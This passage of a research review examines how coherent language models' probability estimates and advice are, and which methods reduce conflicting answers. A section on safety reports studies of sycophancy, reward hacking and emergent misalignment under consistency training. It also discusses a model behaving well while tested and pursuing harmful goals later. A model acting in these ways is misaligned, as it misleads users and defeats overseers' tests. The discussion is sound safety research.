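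These results show that training can replace some of the computation a model would otherwise do at answer time, but not all of it, since the trained version still used starting answers. The test also covers only one question at a time, so it wouldn't detect a conflict like the one between the shipment forecasts.

### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors must conflict

The philosopher Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that any such training has limits. A language model picks each word according to how likely it is to come next, and Goldstein claims that this makes conflicts unavoidable even when the probabilities are perfect.

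Suppose A and B can't both be true, and a model answers yes with probability 0.4 to "Is A true?", 0.4 to "Is B true?" and 0.8 to "Is A or B true?" These probabilities are coherent. But if the model always gives the more likely answer, it says no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B", which can't all be correct.

This may be less of a fault than it looks. A sensible person who had to give a best guess on each question would answer in the same way, and Goldstein acknowledges that some philosophers accept such guesses as rational. The obvious solution is to ask for probabilities instead. Goldstein therefore constructs a second case, in which the model is unsure which of three sets of probabilities to state:

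| Token probability | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. The most likely answer is 30% for A and 40% for B. For "A or B", two rows give 30%, so that answer is the most likely, with a total probability of 0.6. The model therefore outputs 30%, 40% and 30%. Someone who bought $1 tickets on A and on B at those prices and sold one on "A or B" would lose 40 cents whatever happened. Picking answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would be worse, because the model could then give different figures for the same question.

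Goldstein notes that a person with the same uncertainty would take the weighted average of the three rows. That gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B", which are coherent. Software that can read a model's token probabilities could calculate this average too. The conflict in this case comes from reporting only the most likely figure, so a developer can avoid it without abandoning next-word prediction.

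The argument also rests on two assumptions that Goldstein examines. One is that the model's probability of saying yes depends on what a question means, so that its probability for "A or B" is the sum of its probabilities for A and for B. A model could avoid the first conflict by always saying no to "A or B" once it was set to say no to A and to B. Goldstein replies that such a model would predict text less well, because the training text includes many people who accept A, and they usually accept "A or B" as well.

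The other assumption is that the model spreads its probability over more than one row. If it put all its probability on the first row, it would always answer 30%, 40% and 70%. Goldstein thinks such certainty is unlikely, since the training text contains varied opinions and training discourages extreme predictions.

Both replies appeal to the demands of predicting text, but developers can train a model further after it has learned to do that. Goldstein treats this later training as irrelevant to the argument, yet rewarding coherent groups of answers would favour exactly the changes that text prediction discourages. Finished assistants can also be quite sure of their answers. The model that Andrews and Sarkar studied most closely nearly always repeated its answers and was still incoherent, so Goldstein's mechanism can't be the main explanation there. Goldstein's argument is better evidence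 of a trade-off between predicting text and giving coherent answers than of an absolute barrier.

Goldstein also accepts that the barrier disappears within a single conversation. If the conversation already includes the model's answers of 30% for A and 40% for B, the model can calculate that "A or B" should get 70%. This makes later answers fit the earlier ones, whether or not the earlier ones were good. Two employees in separate sessions may still each get a consistent set of answers that conflicts with the other's.

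### One claim in two languages

Goldstein assumes that a model's probabilities depend only on the meaning of the question. Dragonevskiy's proof about authors with two writing styles shows that this may not hold for a perfect predictor of text. The proof applies equally to languages and question formats.

Suppose that equally many authors assert and deny a claim. A share (1 + ρ)/2 of those who assert it write in Russian, and the same share of those who deny it write in English, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The rest write in the other language. The best predictions for the two languages then differ by ρ, so a bettor who buys a ticket on the claim in English and sells one in Russian gains ρ for certain.

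The language of a text provides evidence about its author, so one could object that the model is reasoning correctly. Dragonevskiy agrees, but answers that a user's choice of language is no evidence about whether the claim is true. The developer wants the model to advise users, but training rewarded it for imitating the people who wrote its training text.

This limit on ordinary training is a reason to add a score that compares answers across languages and formats. Someone still has to decide which questions mean the same thing. A question about "the usual working week" may deserve different answers in different languages if each version refers to a different country. Even with both penalties, Dragonevskiy's training left some conflict between formats.

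### Could consistency make a model less safe?

Training a model to agree with itself can also strengthen its faults. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK government's AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models to misbehave, applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the misbehaviour again. One kind trains a model to keep its answer to a plain question when a misleading hint is added. Others have the model produce several answers or revise a draft, then train it on the result.

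In the sycophancy runs, the models learned to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems and were tested on whether they also confirmed wrong ones. Consistency training reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs. It reduced reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, in 63% of 175 runs. It reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of 160 runs. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on something narrow, such as risky financial advice, leads to harmful behaviour elsewhere.

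Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training preserves whatever behaviour is already stable. The sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. When they retrained models on the models' own answers, without selecting or revising them, sycophancy barely changed but reward hacking still fell. This suggests that selecting and revising the answers caused the increase in sycophancy.

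The danger may be smaller for models that have had the usual assistant training. In the Llama models, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in versions without that training but hardly changed in versions with it. The experiments don't directly test Andrews's penalty, because their methods encouraged similar answers to similar questions and did not use linked probabilities. Still, a stable fault could satisfy that penalty too. Africa and Mani advise developers to remove such faults before consistency training and test for them again afterwards.

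Pres and colleagues discuss a more speculative risk in an appendix. Forming a stable picture of itself may be an efficient way for a model to behave consistently across many situations and describe its own behaviour accurately. That picture could also help it recognise when it is being tested and plan accordingly. If its goals were harmful, it could behave well while being tested and pursue them later.

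They don't think this is a decisive objection. In their view, a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report an intention to deceive, and a deception would be harder to keep up across many linked questions. But a deceptive model's answers could all agree, so some of the questions must concern behaviour that investigators can check independently. Africa and Mani did not test deceptive models, but they expect deception to be a coherent fault, the kind that consistency training tended to strengthen in their experiments. Goldstein also suggests that exploitability could help people control a hostile AI. If so, successful coherence training would weaken that safeguard.

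## How incoherent current models are

Whether any of these remedies is worth the computation depends first on how incoherent the assistant's answers are. A developer can probably leave the answers alone if they miss coherence by a fraction of a percentage point, but if they miss it by twenty points, people who rely on them will make incompatible plans. Tests from 2026 found models at both ends of this range, and a model that does well on one kind of question can do much worse on another.

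### Stock forecasts in separate sessions

Andrews and Sarkar made the most detailed of these measurements, with 365,100 queries about stock returns. They used 100 cases, two stocks on each of 50 trading days between August and December 2025. In each case the model saw the stock's last 60 daily returns, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, but not the company's name. It forecast the next day's return, which could fall below −1, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. These four ranges combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as a return below −1 or a return outside the range from 0 to 1. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate session, as if 14 users had each asked one.

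The test covered fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both now have successors. None of the fifteen was fully coherent. The mean arbitrage profit, the largest guaranteed gain per unit staked, ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2.

A profit of 0.002 means that moving each of the 14 answers by at most 0.2 percentage points would make them coherent. A claim and its negation would have that profit if their probabilities added up to 100.4%. An error that small would change few decisions. If a backup supplier costs $1,000 and a late shipment would lose the buyer $3,000, the buyer should pay for the backup when the chance of arrival on time is below 66.7%. An error of 0.2 points matters only if the forecast is within 0.2 points of that threshold. At a profit of 0.199, at least one answer has to move by about 20 points.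 A model would get that score if it gave both a claim and its negation 70%. The shipment forecasts of 70% and 45% fall in between, with a profit of 0.075.

Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the profit varied across cases. It was at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six. Rounding explains almost none of this, since the models gave four decimal places, and rounding at that precision can produce a profit of at most 0.00005.

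The arbitrage profit varied by a factor of nearly 100 across models, but their accuracy differed much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The models ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean the same order.

Part of the contrast arises because tomorrow's return is very hard to predict. If scaled returns followed a bell curve exactly, a forecaster who knew only the curve would score about 0.205 on these 14 events, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25. A good model therefore has little room to outscore a weaker one. On subjects where knowledge helps more, accuracy might vary much more than it did here.

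### What made the forecasts more or less coherent

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B. They chose it partly because it was unusually coherent in early trials, so it is not a typical model.

Models were less coherent when questions combined two forecasts. One test with two stocks in the prompt had questions about each stock separately, then about all 16 combinations of ranges, such as stock A below −1 and stock B above 1. Adding the combinations raised the mean profit by 0.0024, more than the whole profit in the original test. Questions that combined several days also raised the mean profit.

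Some increase was to be expected, because adding questions to a list can never lower the arbitrage profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared lists of equal length. Some lists split one event into all its parts, so the probabilities of the parts had to add up to that of the event. For example, the event that stock A is below −1 was split into four joint questions, one for each range stock B could fall in. Other lists had just as many joint questions but took them from different events, so no such sum applied. The profit was higher for the complete lists, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 in a similar comparison for two days. The model saw only one question at a time, so it had no reason to answer either kind of list more carelessly, but only the complete lists could show that the parts did not add up to the whole.

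Extra information did not reliably help. A table showing how often past returns had fallen in each range lowered the profit, but instructions to count those frequencies and then apply judgment raised it considerably, although they pointed to the same figures. Naming the company raised it slightly, and adding a news headline about it raised the profit much more. A likely reason is that the model has to work out again in every session what the headline implies, and doesn't always reach the same view.

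The profit also rose when the prompt included a short personal note from the user. At least six of the seven notes had this effect, including remarks that the user had drunk coffee that morning and that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from a note saying the user felt optimistic and one saying the user knew little about forecasting but their "gut says the probability is around 70%". At worst, irrelevant details raised the profit about tenfold.

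A small pull towards a mentioned figure is enough to make the model's answers much less coherent. Suppose the model would give an event 30% and its negation 70%, and a mention of 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way towards that figure. The answers become 34% and 70%, which add up to 104%. The profit is then 0.02, ten times the model's usual level.

The gut feeling is a debatable case because it gives the model some evidence, however weak. The same note came with every question, as if 14 users had each thought their own event 70% likely. A model that deferred slightly to each user would be incoherent without having made a mistake in any one session. The phone battery gives the model no evidence, so this defense does not apply to it.

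GPT-OSS-120B can give coherent forecasts when it sees all the questions together. Asking all 14 in one prompt brought the profit almost to zero, about what rounding could produce. Pairing each event with its negation also helped, but pairing events that were less closely related logically made the answers less coherent than asking about each event alone. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because the model nearly always gave the same answer.

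All these results concern one subject with unusually tidy questions, and all but the comparison of models concern only GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar have not shown that the models would rank the same if every prompt included a headline. Even the date mattered, since the profit on questions about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead was between 0.007 and 0.008, nearly four times the figure for the next day.

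### Everyday scenarios

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, wrote 60 short scenarios, such as one about a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. Fourteen models gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%, by an average of 4 to 17 points. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave totals below 100%, by 5 and 8 points.

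Both studies tested GPT-OSS-120B. Its probabilities of success and failure added up to 106.3% on average, which means an average profit of at least 0.03. That is about 15 times its score on the stock forecasts, and it comes from two questions instead of 14. The models answered in whole percentages, but rounding can change any total by at most one point.

When a scenario stated the relevant frequency, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it and the totals were exact. The gap appeared only when a model had to come up with a probability itself. This may explain why GPT-OSS-120B did so well on stocks, since 60 past returns supply much of the answer.

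The direction of the error seems to depend partly on the developer. Cho and Koshiyama found that assistant training lowered the totals in all five Qwen models they tested and raised them in all four Llama models.

### Different ways of reading a probability

The result also depends on how someone gets a probability out of the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared Jev, which returns probabilities directly, with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model. Each of their 160 items had three possible labels, for instance that one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it did not, which made 480 pairs of questions.

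Qwen's probabilities were obtained in two ways, by having the model write them down and by calculating how likely it was to begin its reply with "yes" rather than "no".

| 480 pairs of a claim and its negation | Jev | Qwen, written | Qwen, next-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total from 100% | 6.4 points | 12.2 points | 29.3 points |
| Pairs more than 10 points off | 19.0% | 11.9% | 66.5% |
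| Pairs with "yes" favoured both times | 31 | 47 | 4 |
| Pairs with "no" favoured both times | 1 | 10 | 196 |

Jev was the most coherent on average, but its error was still about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce. Its errors were largest where its answers were uncertain. Qwen's written figures were off by more than ten points less often than Jev's, but some were very far off. Qwen's written answers added up to 105% on average rather than 100%, while its next-word probabilities added up to 74%, so a score for its incoherence means little without knowing how the probabilities were obtained.

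Putting all ten questions about an item into one request did not reduce Jev's average error, which stayed at 6.4 points, although it had removed nearly all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The difference may be that a language model writes its answers in order, so each answer can depend on the earlier ones, while Jev returns only numbers. This is a guess, because Jev's design is not public.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, mainly measured confidence without asking the model for probabilities. They put each question to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking 16 times and treated the share of matching answers as its confidence. Each question had two steps. An invented example is "In what year was the founder of this firm born?" They asked the whole question, then asked only the second step and supplied the answer to the first, here the founder's name.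 The shorter question looks easier, but the model's confidence was lower on it 31% of the time. Five other models showed the same pattern in 14 to 40% of cases on a smaller set.

These rates probably overstate the incoherence. A model may wrongly believe that the founder was a celebrity whose birth year it knows. Even a perfectly coherent reasoner with that belief would become less confident about the founder's birth year after learning that the founder was someone obscure. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that agreement between repeated answers may not reflect what a model believes.

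Asking Qwen to state its confidence instead lowered the rate to 4.9%, but only because Qwen gave almost everything a confidence near 100%. On another set of factual questions, it did this even for answers that excluded one another, so its confidence in the different answers to a single question added up to about 600% on average.

Some of the incoherence may arise between what a model represents internally and what it reports. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal states, to estimate how likely 12 open models took various statements to be true. The resulting probabilities were close to coherent, typically needing a correction of between 0.015 and 0.062, depending on the subject. But the probes were trained on statements with known labels, so some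 of the coherence may come from the probes rather than the models. The test also covered only two statements at a time, along with the probability of one given the other.

### Textbook rules and richer links

Cho and Koshiyama also tested five models on the conjunction rule, which says that two things together can't be more likely than either alone. Psychologists have long known that people break this rule. On 50 items in English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke it. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

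The same models did much worse on what Cho and Koshiyama call dose-response order. This test presents versions of a scenario with steadily stronger evidence, such as a student studying for one evening, then two, three and four. The estimates should move in one direction, but the models reversed the order in 28 to 33% of cases. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects one-step rules more readily than judgments over a whole sequence. Unlike violations of the conjunction rule, these reversals don't break any law of probability, because a third evening of study need not help. Nobody could therefore build a Dutch book from the reversals alone.

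Most of these results fit a pattern in which models pass simple textbook checks but fail when more answers have to agree. GPT-OSS-120B did worse on questions that combined two stocks or several days. Jev's average error was 6.4 points for a claim and its negation but 14 points for three labels that should have added up to 100%.

In an older paper, *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) found something similar with simple comparisons. They asked models which of two items came earlier, for all 190 pairs in sets of 20 items. Even DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two of the strongest reasoning models at the time, gave answers that could not all fit one timeline.

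The negation rule is an important exception to this pattern. It is as simple as any of the rules, but all 16 models broke it on everyday scenarios. One reason is that some rules leave more room for error than others. If a model gives A 60% and "A and B" 40%, either answer can be ten points off without breaking the conjunction rule. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to exactly 100%, so an error in one breaks the rule unless an opposite error in the other cancels it. A low failure rate on the conjunction rule is therefore weak evidence that a model's probabilities are coherent.

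Coherence also depends on whether the model can see its other answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 sets of forecasting questions against rules such as the requirement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. In separate chats, the models broke almost every rule in more than half of the sets. Within one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of the sets and Gemma-4-31B in only one of the 30. Filbry and colleagues counted violations regardless of size, so many may have been small. Still, the results suggest that these models can follow the rules and break them mostly because they can't see their other answers.

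### Conflicting advice

Most people ask an assistant for advice more often than for a probability. Practical guidance accounts for 28.8% of ChatGPT conversations worldwide, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026). *How2Everything* (2026) estimates that how-to advice alone comes to tens or hundreds of millions of exchanges a day.

Models can also give conflicting advice. In one case from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a model treated fair distribution as an absolute duty in one reply and allowed a policy that violated it in another. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) discusses chatbots that are given both sides of a quarrel and tell each person that they were not in the wrong.

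Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, took 270 real requests for online security and privacy advice and put each to five models ten times. The commercial models gave better advice than the open ones, but sometimes contradicted themselves from one run to the next. Llama 4 was the most consistent and gave the worst advice. These requests are closer to ordinary use than a stock forecast, but the study tests whether a model's answers agree when the same question is repeated, rather than when it is asked linked questions.

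Tests of a model's forecasts may also be a poor guide to its advice. In a small trial with seven models and ten scenarios, Cho and Koshiyama asked how strongly each model would recommend acting and, separately, not acting. Six of the seven leaned towards caution, although most models had overestimated the chance of success. This is not strictly incoherent, because weak recommendations to act and not to act don't contradict each other in the way two probabilities can. But a developer who corrected a model's forecasts for optimism could easily make its advice too cautious.

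Researchers would need real conversations to measure incoherence in ordinary use. A firm whose staff share an assistant could supply records of the questions that different people ask about the same matter. The researchers could ask current models those questions in fresh sessions, with the same documents each time. Judges could then decide whether one person could act on all the answers at once. Repeating some questions word for word would show how much of the conflict between answers is random.

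The most useful quantity to measure would be q, the chance that a check finds a conflict that could change what somebody does. Suppose one question in 50 has a linked question elsewhere, and one in ten of those pairs conflicts seriously enough to matter. Then q is 0.002. If the delay from a check costs $0.10 and the net chance that a repair helps (r) is 0.2, checking is worthwhile only when more than $250 is at stake. If staff plan around the same few shipments all day, nearly every question has a linked one, so q is close to 0.1 and the threshold drops to about $5.

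## Whether more computation at answer time buys coherence

Finding a conflict only helps if the assistant can repair it without too much delay. The rule for checking accounts for this with r, the net chance that a repair helps, and D, the loss from the delay. Both vary with the repair method. For GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts, asking all the questions in one prompt worked almost perfectly, while averaging repeated answers hardly helped. Researchers have also tested longer reasoning, checking by rewording, logic solvers and software that makes a model's replies repeatable.

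### Longer reasoning

Longer reasoning is the easiest method to adopt, since a developer or user only has to change a setting. Potash's *Latent Coherence*, published in October 2026, provides the most direct evidence on it. The paper compared two ways of reaching the same probability in seven current models. Each model received a short set of records and answered every question in a separate session.

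In one example, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The records state how often careful and careless sources are right, and how each source has done before. One question asks directly how likely the plant is to close. Four others ask how likely it is that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful or careless, and how likely closure is in each case. The correct answers are 25.8% and 74.2% for the newspaper, and 11.4% and 37.4% for closure. The law of total probability then gives

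0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

which is also the correct answer to the direct question.

The residual is the gap between a model's two routes in log-odds,

r = logit P(X) − logit Σ P(z) P(X | z), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This r is different from the r in the checking rule. If a model answers 40% when asked directly but its other answers imply 30.7%, its residual is 0.41. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 2.5 percentage points.

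| Model | Average size of residual | Persistent part | Noise from rewording | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
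| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and wrote the fewest reasoning tokens. Grok, Gemini and GLM wrote about 9 to 18 times as many and were less coherent. DeepSeek wrote the most and was the third most coherent.

This comparison can't show how longer reasoning would affect any one model, because the seven models differ in developer, size, training and effort setting. Four ran at medium effort, GLM and DeepSeek ran at high, and Grok ran at low because Potash expected a medium run to cost about $94.

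Potash therefore also looked within each model. GPT reasoned less on questions where it was less coherent (tokens and residual size correlated at −0.22), while Haiku reasoned more (+0.25). But a hard question can both lengthen the reasoning and increase the conflict, so comparing different wordings of the same question is a fairer test. Those correlations were between −0.08 and +0.13, and none differed clearly from zero.

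That is evidence against a large effect, but not against a modest one. It relies on the variation in length at one setting, which may be far smaller than the difference between low and maximum effort. With only 83 cases per model, a correlation of 0.2 in either direction would be compatible with the data for several models.

Longer reasoning might not help, because the model has no access to its other answers, however long it reasons. Reasoning can make separate answers agree only by leading each of them to the same view of the facts. This works when the model can calculate the answer. On the simpler items that stated every number, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055. On the hardest items, which used phrases such as "almost always correct" and asked about claims with several linked parts, the average residual was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Vague wording alone doesn't explain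 these high residuals, because six of the seven models stayed at or below 0.11 on fault-diagnosis items that also described probabilities in words.

### Noise and persistent conflict

Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that", to separate random variation from persistent incoherence. If an item's residuals were +0.6, 0 and −0.6, they would average zero, so its conflicts would look like noise. A residual of +0.3 in all three wordings would instead indicate a conflict that rewording doesn't remove.

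The size of the persistent part is the square root of

(average of r̄²) − σ²/3,

where r̄ is an item's mean residual over the three wordings and σ² is the average variance between wordings. The subtraction is necessary because the mean of three noisy values still contains a third of the noise variance. Without it, a model with no persistent conflict would seem to have some.

GLM and Gemini have the same average residual, 0.26, and about the same noise, but the persistent part is 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. If the noise in different wordings is independent, averaging over ten wordings would cut GLM's typical residual from about 0.54 to 0.20. Gemini's would fall from 0.57 to 0.32, and no number of wordings would bring it below 0.28. These typical residuals are root mean squares, which give large gaps more weight than the averages in the table do. With either model, the developer would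 pay for ten times as many answers. The margins of error for the two models overlap, so the real difference may be smaller.

Repeating one wording ten times would probably do less, because it can't remove whatever that particular wording contributes.

DeepSeek has the second-lowest noise but the largest share of persistent conflict. It was almost exact on most items, with a median residual of 0.013, but consistently wrong on a few, even though each of its answers already takes nearly 17,000 reasoning tokens. Resampling would therefore do little for it.

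### Which answer to repair

A large residual is a useful warning. Within every model, items with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was roughly two to five times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was below 0.1. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two different answers to the same question can't both be right. But the assistant can calculate the residual without knowing the correct answer, so it could recheck the evidence or ask a person when the residual is large.

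Knowing which answer to change is harder. When the two routes disagreed badly, the calculated answer was more often the better one for Gemini and the worse one for Haiku. DeepSeek resembled Haiku. Its calculated answer was closer to the truth in only 38% of these cases, mostly because it misjudged how likely each possibility was. For Grok and GLM, the two routes gave the better answer equally often. Always using the calculated answer would therefore help Gemini but harm Haiku and DeepSeek.

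But a model sometimes answers each part of a problem correctly and still gets the overall answer wrong. One item described batteries from two production lines, some charged quickly and others slowly. DeepSeek had to estimate what share of the batteries would keep most of their capacity if all of them were charged slowly. It answered 67.35%, the rate among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly. That was too high because those batteries came mostly from the line whose batteries lasted longer. DeepSeek's separate answers about each line were all correct and implied the true figure, 60.5%.

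The calculated answer beat the direct one on only 39 to 49% of all items, depending on the model. Using it instead would have raised the average error for four of the seven models and lowered it slightly for the other three. The calculation also takes four or six extra queries, so a developer could pay several times as much and get a worse answer.

### Studies in which reasoning helped

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning made models' preferences more rational, meaning that they satisfied the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern more often. The study compared the small open model Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on and off, and a reasoning version of Olmo3 with one trained to follow instructions without reasoning.

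One test offers $100 today or $105 tomorrow, then offers the same options in the opposite order. A model fails if its choice changes with the order. Another test offers $20 for certain or a gamble that pays either $30 or $10, with the chance of $30 rising from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points. The model should switch from the $20 to the gamble only once.

In the second test, the prompt tells the model to maximise its money, so each question has an answer the model can calculate. The gamble is better whenever p is above 50%. A model that calculates correctly each time will be consistent without comparing its answers, as the models were on Potash's simpler calculations. Reasoning can also correct careless answers. In a related test about gambles, the version of Olmo3 without reasoning mostly chose according to the order of the options.

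But reasoning can also lead a model to a bad choice. Tak and colleagues told Qwen3 to pretend to be afraid, then asked it to compare an action that saves one life with another that saves either three or five. After long reasoning about fear and certainty, the model chose to save one. If an assistant adapts to its users' moods in this way, more reasoning could make its answers to a nervous buyer and a calm colleague disagree more.

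Models can also rank options consistently without reasoning. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) measured choices that models made in a single token. Their transitivity scores, where 1 means no circular preferences, ranged from 0.957 to 1.000. The weakest result was on the rule that Sen's dinner guest breaks, that adding a third option should not change the choice between two others. These tests differ too much from those of Tak and colleagues for a direct comparison, but they suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the axiom.

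The distinction between noise and persistent conflict matters for preferences too. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that a decision-maker who chooses differently on different occasions isn't necessarily irrational. Tak and colleagues took only the model's most likely answer to each question, so their scores don't distinguish a near tie from a firm preference.

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment*, by Qian and He, also concludes that longer reasoning improves rationality, with diminishing returns. However, they measure irrationality by sampling 64 answers to a question and subtracting the average quality from the quality of the best, which doesn't involve axioms or linked questions. If a model solves a maths problem in 40 of 64 attempts, the best answer scores 1 and the average is 0.625, so the gap is 0.375. The gap is zero both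 for a model that always fails and for one that always succeeds.

Qian and He varied the amount of reasoning from none to 2,048 tokens within each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Tülu-3-8B on school maths problems, the gap was 0.080 with no reasoning, 0.456 with 64 tokens and 0.107 with 2,048. By this measure, 64 tokens of reasoning made the model less reliable, while 2,048 left it almost as reliable as it was with none. Average accuracy levelled off at about 256 tokens on these problems and at about 1,024 on a harder set. On the hardest competition problems, accuracy stayed close to zero while the gap kept growing, because longer reasoning occasionally produced a correct answer that the model couldn't repeat.

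The gap therefore mostly measures variation between attempts, which voting can reduce. On the harder set, choosing the most common of 32 answers instead of two cut Tülu's gap from about 0.29 to below 0.10.

| Study | Comparison | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Coherence* | Seven models, and differences in length within each | Agreement between linked probabilities | No clear link with length for the same question |
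| Tak and colleagues | Reasoning or no reasoning | Consistency of preferences | Better with reasoning |
| Qian and He | 0 to 2,048 reasoning tokens | Gap between the best and average answer | Usually rises, then falls |
| *Confirming Our Biases?* | Medium or high effort | Effect of slanted prompts | Almost no difference |

The last of these, *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), tested whether prompts could push models towards one side on ten topics. Models followed the slant about equally often at medium and high effort. Of the four studies, this one comes closest to the developer's choice between some reasoning and more, but it didn't test linked probabilities.

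These findings are compatible. Turning reasoning on helps a model that would otherwise misread a question or skip a calculation, but nobody has shown that increasing the amount of reasoning makes the model's separate judgments agree.

### Verification and solvers

A model can check whether its answer stays the same when the question is reworded, instead of reasoning for longer. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, built a system that does this for mathematics and science questions. The model solves the problem, then writes several rewordings of it, usually four. The system looks for the point in the solution where the rewordings make the model most likely to write something else. At that point it tries ten different tokens, and the model completes each version of the solution for the original question and every rewording. The system keeps the answer on which most of the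 rewordings agree with the original.

In one problem, 7,000 of 10,000 spectators are men, and the rest are women and children, with five times as many children as women. The model started by calculating "the number of women" as 3,000, and so found 15,000 children. When it wrote "remaining" instead of "women", it first calculated the number of remaining spectators and correctly found 2,500 children.

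The method raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on school maths problems from 77.4% to 88.2%. Choosing the most common of 48 ordinary solutions gave only 80.6%. But the method took about six to eight times as long as a single solution, even though the 50 continuations for each problem could run in parallel.

Little of that gain came from checking agreement. When Shi and colleagues kept the search for alternative steps but replaced the rewordings with a simple majority vote, accuracy was still 87.2%. The rewordings added one percentage point on these problems and about two on a harder set. The method also checks each question separately, so the two conflicting shipment forecasts could both pass.

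A solver can enforce the logic between statements and may itself take almost no time to run. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) tested one on puzzles about the order of up to seven objects, using models small enough for a laptop. The model translates each sentence into a constraint, such as "the red book is before the blue book". A program checks the constraints against the original text and corrects some common errors. The solver then tries every possible order (5,040 for seven objects).

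| Method, with Qwen3-4B on 120 puzzles | Correct | Time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 31.7% | 3.6 seconds |
| Most common of five answers | 28.3% | 16.5 seconds |
| Translation and solver, with corrections | 93.3% | 11.3 seconds |

The solver ran for about three milliseconds of those 11.3 seconds, and translation by the model took nearly all the rest. Voting took even longer and didn't help. With seven objects, the direct answer was right on only one of 40 puzzles, so voting rarely had a correct answer to select.

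Translation also caused most of the errors. Without the program's corrections, the same translations led to the right answer only 27.5% of the time. A second model, Gemma, reached 37.5% with the full method, barely above the 35% it reached when it answered directly. On another set of ordering puzzles, a third model, Phi, fell from 18.3% to 4.2%. Qwen's final answer was right 99% of the time when its corrected translation matched the puzzle completely and always wrong when it didn't, although the wrong answers still satisfied every constraint the solver had received.

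An assistant for a firm could make a similar mistake. If it wrongly linked two different shipments, the solver would change two reasonable forecasts to remove a conflict that didn't exist. Attaching shipment numbers to forecasts would avoid much of this translation and make the solver faster and safer.

### The price of repeatable answers

Faghih and colleagues found that identical requests can get different replies even without random sampling. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, starts its explanation with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240.

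A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions, which can slightly change the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text is then generated from that token. One user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

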